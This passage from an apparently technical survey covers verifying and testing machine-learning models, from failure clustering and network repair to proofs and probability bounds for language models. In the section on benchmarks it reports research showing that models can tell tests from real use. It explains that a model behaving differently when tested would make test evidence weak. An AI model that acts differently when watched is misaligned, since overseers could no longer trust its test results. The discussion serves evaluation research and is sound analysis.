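Almost any retrained network would beat the original on these pictures, because they are the original's own failures. Retraining on the counterexamples also beat retraining on the altered copies, which is a fairer comparison. A search guided by the error table found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, while random choice found 103. But the training and test pictures came from the same program, so the experiment does not show that the network improved on real roads.

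The explanations are less convincing than the retraining results. Ashmore and colleagues quote the finding about white cars driving away on forest roads as a comprehensible explanation, but it rests on a combination of features that appeared in 13 of 500 counterexamples. The error table contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often the network fails on such scenes. If the program drew 15 of them, the network nearly always fails, but if it drew 500, the network rarely does.

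Dreossi and colleagues also interpret one of their statistics in two opposite ways. They calculate the direction in which the failures vary most. They first explain that a large weight for a feature in this direction means the network fails whatever that feature's value is. But they then find a large weight for brightness and conclude that the network is sensitive to brightness. A developer would ignore brightness under the first interpretation but collect darker and lighter pictures under the second.

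The technique later became part of a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, which *VERIFAI* (2019) describes.

### Grouping failures without a scene description

Real photographs don't come with a list of settings. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) presents HUDD, a tool that instead groups failing images by how the network reacts to them. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) explains the procedure. For each failing image, HUDD calculates a heatmap that records how much each neuron contributed to the output. It then groups images with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that they failed for the same reason. Engineers look at each group to work out what the images have in common.

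In a network that classifies gaze direction, different groups of failures needed different remedies. Some groups contained eyes looking close to the border between two directions, so the developers needed more training pictures of such cases. Another group contained closed eyes, which fit none of the network's output classes, so the developers had to add one. Another contained unlikely face positions that came from the simulator. Retraining on all the failures would have addressed only the borderline cases.

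Groups also help teams count faults instead of failures, which *CAFD* (2026) considers a highly misleading basis for comparing test methods.

A count of groups is useful only if the groups correspond to real causes. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) tested this with causes the researchers had planted. When all causes were equally common, the best method found 96.7% of them, and on average 94.3% of the images in a group had the same cause. With rare causes, it still found 90%, but the groups were more mixed.

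*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) used a more practical check, which was to retrain a network on most of the images in one group, then test it on the rest of that group and on the other groups. Retraining helped mainly within the same group, as it should if the groups represent different faults. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) repeated the check with the same result, but found that the quality of the groups depended heavily on the technique. For data about Android apps, changing the data compression method lowered the average quality score from 0.87 to −0.21, on a scale from −1 to 1. A team should therefore run the retraining check on its own groups before trusting them.

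In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), a simple rule that rejects three nonexistent operations caught 35% of one model's errors in compiler code, but some of the other errors fit no common pattern.

### Subgroups on which a model does badly

Subgroup discovery avoids the error table's main weakness by considering successes as well as failures. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual definition. A subgroup S is an error slice if

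average error in S − average error on all data > τ

where τ is a threshold that the tester chooses. The paper objects that such a cut-off is sensitive to noise, and instead looks for errors that become steadily more common as a description fits better. For example, if a network misreads more signs as the snow gets heavier, snow is a more credible cause than if one snowy subgroup narrowly passes the threshold.

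Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied subgroup discovery to a network that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. When they divided 22,281 test images by recorded features such as age, sex and camera position, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Across 15 automatically discovered subgroups, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. In one subgroup, which contained many men with a high body mass index, the network detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. A hospital could act on this immediately by sending such patients' images to a specialist. Other subgroups had no clear description, even though the patient records were unusually detailed.

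The most extreme subgroup is partly a product of the method, which groups images by the network's predictions as well as by their appearance. In this subgroup, the network reported an enlarged heart almost every time, so it inevitably had a high detection rate and many false alarms. There is also little evidence that subgroups help developers fix a model. Many images in another weak subgroup showed pacemakers, and retraining with that subgroup's labels raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on healthy and enlarged hearts) on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%. There were only 200 pacemaker images, so this gain could easily be due to chance.

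*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested discovery methods on four data sets with two known groups that cause errors, such as land birds photographed over water. For ordinary networks, the best existing method on each data set produced subgroups whose ten most typical images came from the right group 53% to 75% of the time. On the bird pictures, the same method's subgroups as a whole contained only 5% of images from the right group, so a developer who looked beyond the first ten would have been misled.

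Their own method scored between 78% and 100% on the ten most typical images. It requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts features that people understand, such as the size of a bird, and then uses only those features to choose an answer. The predicted features help developers decide what to change. If the model gets a feature wrong, such as reading a 3 as a 2, they can add more varied pictures of that feature. If all the features are right but the answer is wrong, the training data probably contained too few examples of that combination. However, somebody has to supply or generate labels for the features, and the results apply only to models built this way.

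### Network repair and its side effects

Network repair changes a trained model to correct particular failures. Some methods retrain the whole network on selected or altered data. Others look for weights that affect the output more on inputs the model gets wrong than on those it gets right, then search for better values for those weights.

Changing a weight to fix one error can cause another. Suppose a network measures two features of a sign, a and b, and answers "stop" if 2a − 3b is positive and "yield" otherwise. It misreads a stop sign with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, because the result is −0.2. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.5 corrects this error by changing the result to 0.05. But for a yield sign with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the same change moves the result from −0.2 to 0.2, so the network now misreads it as a stop sign.

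The best evidence on such side effects comes from You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*. They compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers, and used separate data for repair and final testing. The averages were:

| What the method changes | Mistakes corrected | Test images newly misclassified | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
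| Whole network, by retraining | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Particular layers | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Particular neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

The first two columns are percentages of different totals. If a network is wrong on 10% of images, correcting 7.32% of its mistakes fixes about 0.7% of all images, which is less than the 1.72% the network newly gets wrong. Even a repair that corrects many mistakes can achieve little overall. One method corrected 36% of a network's mistakes on small photographs, or about 12.6% of all images, but caused new errors on about 12.4%.

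Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and classifier corrected more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering accuracy, and ten of the 11 involved retraining. Results were also worse for larger networks. A method that corrected over 70% of the mistakes of an 8-layer digit classifier corrected under 3% in a 69-layer network and ruined a 249-layer one. HUDD, which retrains on images chosen from its failure groups, ranked in the top three for accuracy on four of the five classifiers, but made every network less robust to attacks.

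These results leave MV07 largely unsolved. A team can usually remove a single counterexample, but the repaired model may not be better overall. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that existing studies had not reported any repair without new errors. The team also has to repeat its tests and proofs after a repair. There has been more progress on MV08, at least for image classifiers, because failure groups can guide the choice of new data. But these methods offer little help in deciding when to change the model type or training settings.

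Developers can reduce the side effects by running the original and repaired networks together and combining their answers, for example by averaging their confidence scores. This worked for a face classifier in the comparison of repair methods, but how well it works depends on how well each network's confidence reflects its accuracy.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier usually converts its scores into numbers that add up to 1, and people read the highest as its confidence. If a sign classifier returns "stop" with 55% confidence, a car could wait for another frame before acting. Ashmore and colleagues gave confidence levels full marks for comprehensibility, and a percentage is certainly easier to understand than a list of neuron outputs. It is informative only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that answers with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time, and likewise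 for other levels. Testers can check this by sorting answers into bins by confidence and calculating

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A calibration error of zero can still mislead, because it can hide overconfidence in particular conditions. Suppose a classifier assigns 90% confidence to its answer for each of 1,000 signs, 900 seen in clear weather and 100 in fog. It gets 855 of the clear signs right (95%) and 45 of the foggy ones (45%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its calibration error is zero, but in fog it is right only half as often as its confidence implies.

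Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all scores by one constant before converting them into confidence. If the scores are the same in clear weather and fog, the corrected confidence will also be the same, even if the model is less accurate in one of them. The team must therefore measure calibration separately in each condition, so it must know which conditions matter.

The X-ray network had this problem. Bissoto and colleagues found a subgroup of images in which its confidence was systematically too high, and no recorded feature of the patients or images explained why. The network predicted an enlarged heart in nearly all of these images, but only about 61% showed one, and a doctor relying on its confidence would have had no warning.

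### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguish three ways to evaluate explanations. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as the share of images in a failure group that have the same cause. In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people use explanations in a simplified task. In an application-grounded evaluation, users of a real application test the explanations within it. Each is closer to practice than the one before, but more expensive.

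Formal measures can be a poor substitute for evidence from people. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) showed groups of images on which an object detector often failed to 15 computing students with some training in machine learning, who described where they thought it did badly, for example on broccoli on pizza. The researchers then found more images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

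When the students saw random errors, 35% of their descriptions were correct. The share rose to 49% with a discovery method called PlaneSpot and to 73% with another called Domino, but only Domino's improvement was statistically significant. Even with Domino, a company that acted on every description would have wasted about a quarter of its effort.

A description that fitted the images well was no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images in a group, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the methods pick out the failures within a category and leave out the successes. Twenty missed stop signs in snow look like a clear pattern even if the detector found hundreds of others in snow. The students also disagreed. All three people who saw the same group gave the same description for only a quarter of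 the groups. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool called SemSlicer that tries to find every example that fits a description, so that developers can check the description before they act on it.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), 20 participants judged whether they would use GPT-3.5, an older language model, for each of 20 questions. They then learned about its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting its errors, though practice may explain some of this, because no comparison group answered twice without the lesson. On questions about moral scenarios, correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied the lesson's descriptions to questions they did not fit.

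An earlier study found that similar lessons did not improve the accuracy of people's final answers when a language model assisted them. Someone may correctly decide not to trust a model and still not know the answer. An assessor reading a safety case, however, can reject the model or ask for more evidence.

Neither experiment involved engineers who had to improve a model for actual use or assessors who had to approve one. For now, a developer who receives a plausible explanation should test it on fresh examples, including ones the model might get right, before paying for new data.

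## Do the methods work for decision trees, reinforcement learning and language models?

Most proofs so far concern neural networks that receive a fixed set of numbers and have one right answer for each input. Ashmore and colleagues listed verifying other models as an open challenge (MV03), but tool builders still concentrate on neural networks. Tumlin and colleagues list eight kinds of model that NNV3 can handle, all of them neural networks.

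### Tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a distance is below 20 metres. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's output. A tree ensemble combines many trees. For instance, a random forest averages their outputs and a gradient-boosted ensemble adds them.

Suppose a random forest of two trees advises a car whether to brake, based on the distance d to an obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second:

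| Tree | Leaf | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d < 20 | 0.9 |
| 1 | d ≥ 20 | 0.2 |
| 2 | v > 15 | 0.8 |
| 2 | v ≤ 15 and d < 10 | 0.6 |
| 2 | v ≤ 15 and d ≥ 10 | 0.1 |

Taking one leaf from each tree gives six combinations. One is impossible, because d cannot be both at least 20 and below 10. Each of the other five describes a region in which the forest's output is constant, so a verifier can check a property exactly by examining five outputs. For example, only two regions contain distances below 10 metres, and the forest returns 0.85 in one and 0.75 in the other. This proves that its output is at least 0.7 whenever d is below 10.

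VoRF, the tree verifier in the 2019 survey, goes through the path combinations this way. Its successor, VoTE, also handles gradient-boosted ensembles. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) explains that VoTE passes each region to a separate property checker, so an engineer can check a new requirement without changing the search.

Each added tree multiplies the number of leaf combinations, so an ensemble of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has 32^100, or about 10^150. Many are impossible, but *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) points out that the number of distinct regions also grows exponentially, which limits any method that lists them all. The 3-SAT argument for neural networks applies here too. A tree can test the three variables in a clause and return 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, so the outputs of m such trees, one per clause,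 can add up to m only if some assignment makes all m clauses true.

A verifier can often avoid listing the regions by using a form of branch and bound. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) describes how VoTE does this. If the bounds for a region are inconclusive, VoTE picks a tree, divides the region along that tree's leaves, and continues in each part with the remaining trees.

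In the example, tree 1 always returns 0.9 when d is below 10, and tree 2 returns between 0.6 and 0.8. The average is therefore between 0.75 and 0.85, and VoTE can prove the claim without dividing the region. A second claim is that the output is at least 0.6 whenever d is below 20. The bounds are now 0.5 and 0.85, so VoTE has to divide the region. It then finds that the output is only 0.5 when d is between 10 and 20 and v is at most 15, so the claim is false.

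Such methods can handle ensembles that people use in practice. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Hongge Chen, Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reported tight robustness bounds for gradient-boosted ensembles with hundreds of deep trees. Verifiers can also answer questions that a domain expert would ask. For example, the Veritas tool searched a model of football passes for a backward pass that still gave a chance of a goal, and found a cut-back, a pass pulled back from near the goal line.

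Researchers have largely met MV03 for tree ensembles. Trees also tend to be used on tables of measurements or records whose columns have meanings, so engineers can write properties about those columns more easily than about pixels.

### Probabilistic model checking

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy receives information about its surroundings, chooses an action and gets a reward, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Verification has to cover sequences of decisions as well as single ones, because actions that each look harmless may together lead to a collision.

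Engineers often describe the policy's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every possible next state after each action. Consider a delivery robot that starts in open space. It reaches its goal with probability 0.6 and comes near an obstacle with probability 0.4. Near the obstacle, it has two options:

- Driving slowly takes it back to open space with probability 0.9 and causes a collision with probability 0.1.
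- Driving fast takes it to the goal with probability 0.7 and causes a collision with probability 0.3.

Let a be the probability of an eventual collision from open space, and b the probability from near the obstacle. If the policy always drives slowly,

a = 0.4·b and b = 0.1 + 0.9·a

so a is 0.0625. If it always drives fast, b is 0.3 and a is 0.12. A requirement that the robot collide on at most 10% of its journeys is therefore true of the slow policy and false of the fast one.

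A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM, solves equations like these for far larger lists of states. Engineers write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The answer covers journeys of any length, but its accuracy depends on the listed states and probabilities.

The states in this example are easy to interpret because a person chose them. Ashmore and colleagues warn that states a program learns from data are hard to connect to real conditions, and that it is hard to write meaningful properties about them (challenge MV06). For instance, nobody can write a safety requirement that a robot avoid "state 17" without knowing what state 17 represents.

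### AMLAS-RL

One solution is for the verification team to choose its own states, independently of what the policy has learned. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) does this in its example of AMLAS-RL, the version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning. A simulated vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, stay out of unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. Its policy receives 48 range-sensor readings, but the verification team describes each state with four variables: the status of the journey, the remaining energy, the distance to the obstacle and the distance to the unsafe zones. The team uses 5,000 simulated trials to estimate the probabilities of moving between these states, then checks the resulting model with PRISM.

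AMLAS-RL also replaces AMLAS's three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification, because a policy creates its own data as it acts. The developers don't see the verification plan while they build the system. In the example, it includes tests that start the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle:

| Measure | Requirement | 500 random trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
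|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Collides with the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The trials near the obstacle were the most useful because they revealed a weakness that didn't show up in the random trials or the model checker's averages. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to an earlier stage and reconsider its plans.

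They also treat the random trials and the model checking as showing that the vehicle meets its requirements, which is too generous. With 500 trials, the margin of error on 60.8% is about four percentage points. Even if the true rate were 60.8%, the team would need about 10,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that it was above 60%. An average of 15.51 time steps also does not show that every journey takes at most 20, since half could take 5 and the other half 26.

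The formal requirements contain a more basic mistake. The paper uses code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but its formulas swap them. As printed, they require the vehicle to collide at least 60% of the time and reach its goal at most 10% of the time. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a slip in the text. But a model checker would have accepted the printed formulas as valid input, so such a mistake can go unnoticed even for a simple vehicle in a simulator.

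AMLAS-RL therefore partly answers MV06. It works if people can describe the important conditions in a few measurable quantities, but the description may still omit something that affects what happens next. In this example it omits the vehicle's direction, so a vehicle heading towards the obstacle can count as being in the same state as one heading away from it.

### Neural safety certificates

Engineers can sometimes prove that a policy never reaches an unsafe state, without listing states or estimating probabilities. They need a function h, called a safety certificate or barrier function, that satisfies three conditions:

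- h is at least 0 in every starting state.
- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- Whenever h is at least 0, it is still at least 0 after the policy's next action.

If all three hold, h can never become negative, so the system never becomes unsafe.

Suppose a cart is d metres from a wall and moves v metres per time step, where v is a whole number. Braking lowers v by 1 after each step. The cart then needs v + (v − 1) + … + 1 metres to stop, so a suitable certificate is

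h = d − v(v + 1)/2

At d = 10 and v = 4, h is 0. If the policy brakes, the cart moves to d = 6 with v = 3, and h stays at 0. If the policy keeps the cart's speed at 4, the cart moves to d = 6, h falls to −4, and the cart can no longer avoid the wall. The verifier has to prove that the policy brakes in every state where not braking would make h negative.

For more complicated systems, there may be no known formula for h. Developers can then train a second neural network as the certificate and use a verifier to prove the three conditions for the policy and certificate together. If the proof fails, they retrain with the counterexample. The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark of this kind, cersyve, which Ladner and colleagues list among those the tool ACT entered.

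A similar method works when chance affects the outcome. The certificate V must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V's starting value, so if V starts at 0.05, that probability is at most 5%.

Certificates avoid much of MV06 because engineers only have to define the unsafe states, such as d < 0, without interpreting anything the policy has learned. But a certificate depends on an accurate description of how the system moves. On a wet floor, braking might lower the cart's speed by only half as much as the description assumes, and the proof would no longer apply.

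### Why language models are harder to specify

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the program picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

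The set of inputs is hard to define for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, and a verifier cannot use a simple distance to identify which of them have the same meaning. "Take the tablets with food" and "Do not take the tablets with food" differ by two words but give opposite advice. The safeNLP benchmark avoids part of this problem by using a small classifier whose input is already a list of 30 numbers.

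A language model's prompt may have many correct answers, and a small difference in wording can matter. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives the example of laboratory instructions, where "Add" and "Pipette" describe different procedures. The paper studies attackers who tamper with training data, and one of its guarantees is that no token of the answer changes. This protects the exact meaning, but harmless rewording also counts as a failure. A changed token also alters the probabilities of all the tokens after it, so its effects are difficult to contain.

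Evaluators have to turn a requirement such as "the answer must not be harmful" into a test. They use a list of forbidden strings, a program that looks for insecure code, or another model that judges the answer. Each of these can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones, so a guarantee based on one of them covers only what that test can detect.

### Benchmarks and adversarial tests

Because of these difficulties, most evidence about language models comes from tests. Developers run the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. They also use adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful answers. Both methods work on models of any size and can reveal serious failures, but neither can show that no failures remain. Neuron coverage doesn't help much with this, since Ren and colleagues found that it hardly distinguishes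 inputs that cause errors from harmless ones.

Benchmarks lose value if models have seen the questions in training. AMLAS tries to prevent this data leakage with independent verification data, but that is much harder when developers train on a large part of the internet. Their scoring can also be faulty. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software. According to Epoch AI's (2026) page *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

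A single score can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. The lower figure is more relevant to a company whose product answers the same kind of question thousands of times a day.

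Test results may also be misleading if a model can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models can distinguish test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This shows that models could detect tests, but it doesn't show that they behaved differently in them. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, even a million successful tests are weak evidence about its failure rate in use, because the zero-failure bound assumes that the model is equally likely to fail in both settings.

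Testers can reduce this problem by using records of real conversations and by checking whether results change when they make a test look more or less artificial. Neither step rules out a cue that the testers have not noticed.

### What proofs about language models cover

Researchers have been verifying small transformers, the type of network behind language models, for several years. Casadio and colleagues describe DeepT, which uses zonotopes to prove that replacing words with synonyms does not change a transformer's classification. Proofs about models that generate text are more recent.

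Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters. They work with attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each token should influence another. An attention head gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. This fact can make a proof succeed where separate limits on each weight would fail. Suppose a verifier has calculated these limits:

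| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the verifier considered each weight separately, A and B could both have a weight of 0.5, so it could not prove that A always has the most influence. But the weights must add up to 1, and their lowest values already do, so no other weights are possible and A's weight is always 0.2 higher than B's.

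Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 that respond to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences, allowing each number in the tokens' embeddings to change by up to 0.0005. They could prove that the same token kept the highest weight in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. The two heads had been given the same label, so the proofs add information that looking at individual sentences had not provided.

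However, these regions are small. Even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the regions contain no other sentence that a user could type. The results for several layers also rely partly on sampled error estimates, which Zhang and colleagues multiply by a safety factor. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is reassuring but still evidence from testing.

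The method is also slow for larger models. On a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41.1% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Companies can now download models with 70 billion parameters, about 200 times as many.

Statistical methods apply to more kinds of model because they only need to run the model. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) estimate a model's robustness without access to its parameters and compare the estimates with formal verification. Like other estimates from samples, these depend on whether the sampled input changes resemble those that will occur in use.

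### Proofs based on a model's internals

Another idea is to break a large model into parts that people understand and prove something about each part. Researchers often train a simpler network to stand in for part of a language model. One common type, the sparse autoencoder, represents the model's internal state as a short list of active features. People or programs label these features with descriptions such as "cultivating a pathogen", which a safety auditor could read to see what the model is processing.

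Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that these labels can be fragile. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the main features from the growing of pathogens to workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let a dangerous request through. They measured the effect by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a change:

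overlap = (features in both lists) / (features in at least one list)

For GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27 after replacing one word and 0.05 after rephrasing the whole sentence. An overlap of 0.05 means the lists share about two of their 20 features. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model from Google, had higher overlaps of 0.62 and 0.33.

Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to calculate an upper limit on how far the stand-in could differ from the part of the model it represents. Training the autoencoder with verification in mind lowered this limit by about 90%. Yet the verifier could still rule out changes in only two or three of the 20 strongest features. The language model itself may be partly responsible, since its next-token prediction changed after 21% of the single-word replacements.

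The verifier could not follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed a separate set for each layer. A claim about the whole model requires combining such partial results. *BlockCert* (2025) does this with a theorem proved in Lean and applies it to models with up to about 3 billion parameters. It replaces each block of layers with an extracted version, measures the error and calculates how far the errors could grow.

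The difficulty is that errors can multiply on the way. Suppose each of GPT-2's 12 blocks adds an error of at most 0.001 and can double any error it receives. The total could then reach

0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^11) ≈ 4.1

which is over 4,000 times the error of one block. *BlockCert* reports small errors in practice, but it measured them on particular prompts, so the theorem does not turn them into a guarantee for every prompt.

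### Bounds on the probability of a bad answer

For many purposes, it would be enough to know how likely a language model is to give an unacceptable answer to a particular prompt. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a random process so that a probabilistic model checker can analyse it. Each partial answer is a state, and the language model provides the probability of every next token.

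*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) examines a small transformer that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. The model scored 100% on its test set, but that score covers only the plans it produces when it always picks the most likely step. If a factory's software instead picks steps at random according to their probabilities, it will eventually choose some unlikely ones. Using PRISM, the researchers found failures that the accuracy score did not reveal.

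Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, apply a similar idea to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Their program explores the most likely partial answers first and keeps track of three totals: the probability of complete answers that are acceptable, of complete answers that are not, and of everything it has not yet resolved. The true probability of an acceptable answer must then lie between

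acceptable and acceptable + unresolved

Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.65 and the unacceptable ones 0.15, leaving 0.2 unresolved. The probability that the model gives an acceptable answer is then between 0.65 and 0.85. If the requirement is 0.9, the program can report that the prompt is risky without examining the remaining answers.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, and called a prompt safe if the model had at least a 90% chance of an acceptable answer. For comparison, they also drew answers at random and used those to calculate the same kind of bound:

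| Model | Certified risky | Certified safe | Undecided | Certified risky by random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 4 |

BEAVER needed about two minutes per prompt. This is the strongest evidence here that a method with mathematical bounds can produce useful results for a language model of practical size. BEAVER only adds up the probabilities that the network returns, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is analysing the network's layers.

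Each of its guarantees covers only one prompt and answers of at most 32 tokens, so a response that became toxic later would count as acceptable. An automatic classifier decided what was toxic. Extending the method to longer answers is hard because the number of likely continuations grows quickly with length. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which an outside customer may not be able to get.

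The same program can test whether it is safe to judge a model by its written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where two reasoning models had drafted secure code before giving their final answer. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code, a risk that a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

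### The debate about guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much stronger guarantees for advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers provide a proof of safety with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can check. The cart example has small versions of all three: the rule for how the cart moves, the requirement that d never fall below 0, and the proof about h.

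Supporters argue that tests will be inadequate for systems more capable than their testers, especially if those systems can tell when they are being tested. They also point out that nobody has to prove anything about the inside of a huge network. An AI system could design a small controller and write a proof that the controller is safe, and a simple program could check the proof before anyone used the controller. Dalrymple set up a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, to pursue this approach.

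Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. A proof that a drug or a piece of advice is harmless would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions and a far more detailed model of human bodies or behaviour than anyone has. Some supporters have accepted a version of this point. Sanjit Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, also co-wrote the emergency-braking study, in which he and his colleagues considered a proof unrealistic for such a complex system.

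Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it includes uncertainty. A cautious model of the cart might allow for braking that lowers the speed by anywhere from 0.5 to 1 per step, and a proof for that whole range would cover wet and dry floors. A monitor could also switch to a safe backup when measurements fall outside the range. This works for a cart because stopping is safe, but the right range and backup are less clear for a system that gives medical or political advice.

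Developments since 2024 have weakened the practical objection that proofs require too much expert labour. An AI tool has already written most of vibecheck, a leading verifier. If AI systems continue to take over such work, the labour needed to write proofs may no longer be a major obstacle. The main disagreement would remain, because faster proof-writing doesn't establish whether the world model is accurate or the specification is right. The swapped codes in the AMLAS-RL example show how easily authors can miss an error in their own specification.

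The proposal is therefore most plausible for systems that people can already describe well, such as vehicles on a closed site or parts of a power grid. A trial on such a system could test the main objection. Engineers would install a controller with a safety proof and record every mission on which the measurements left the range the world model allows. If there were no such missions, the zero-failure bound would give an upper limit on how often they happen.
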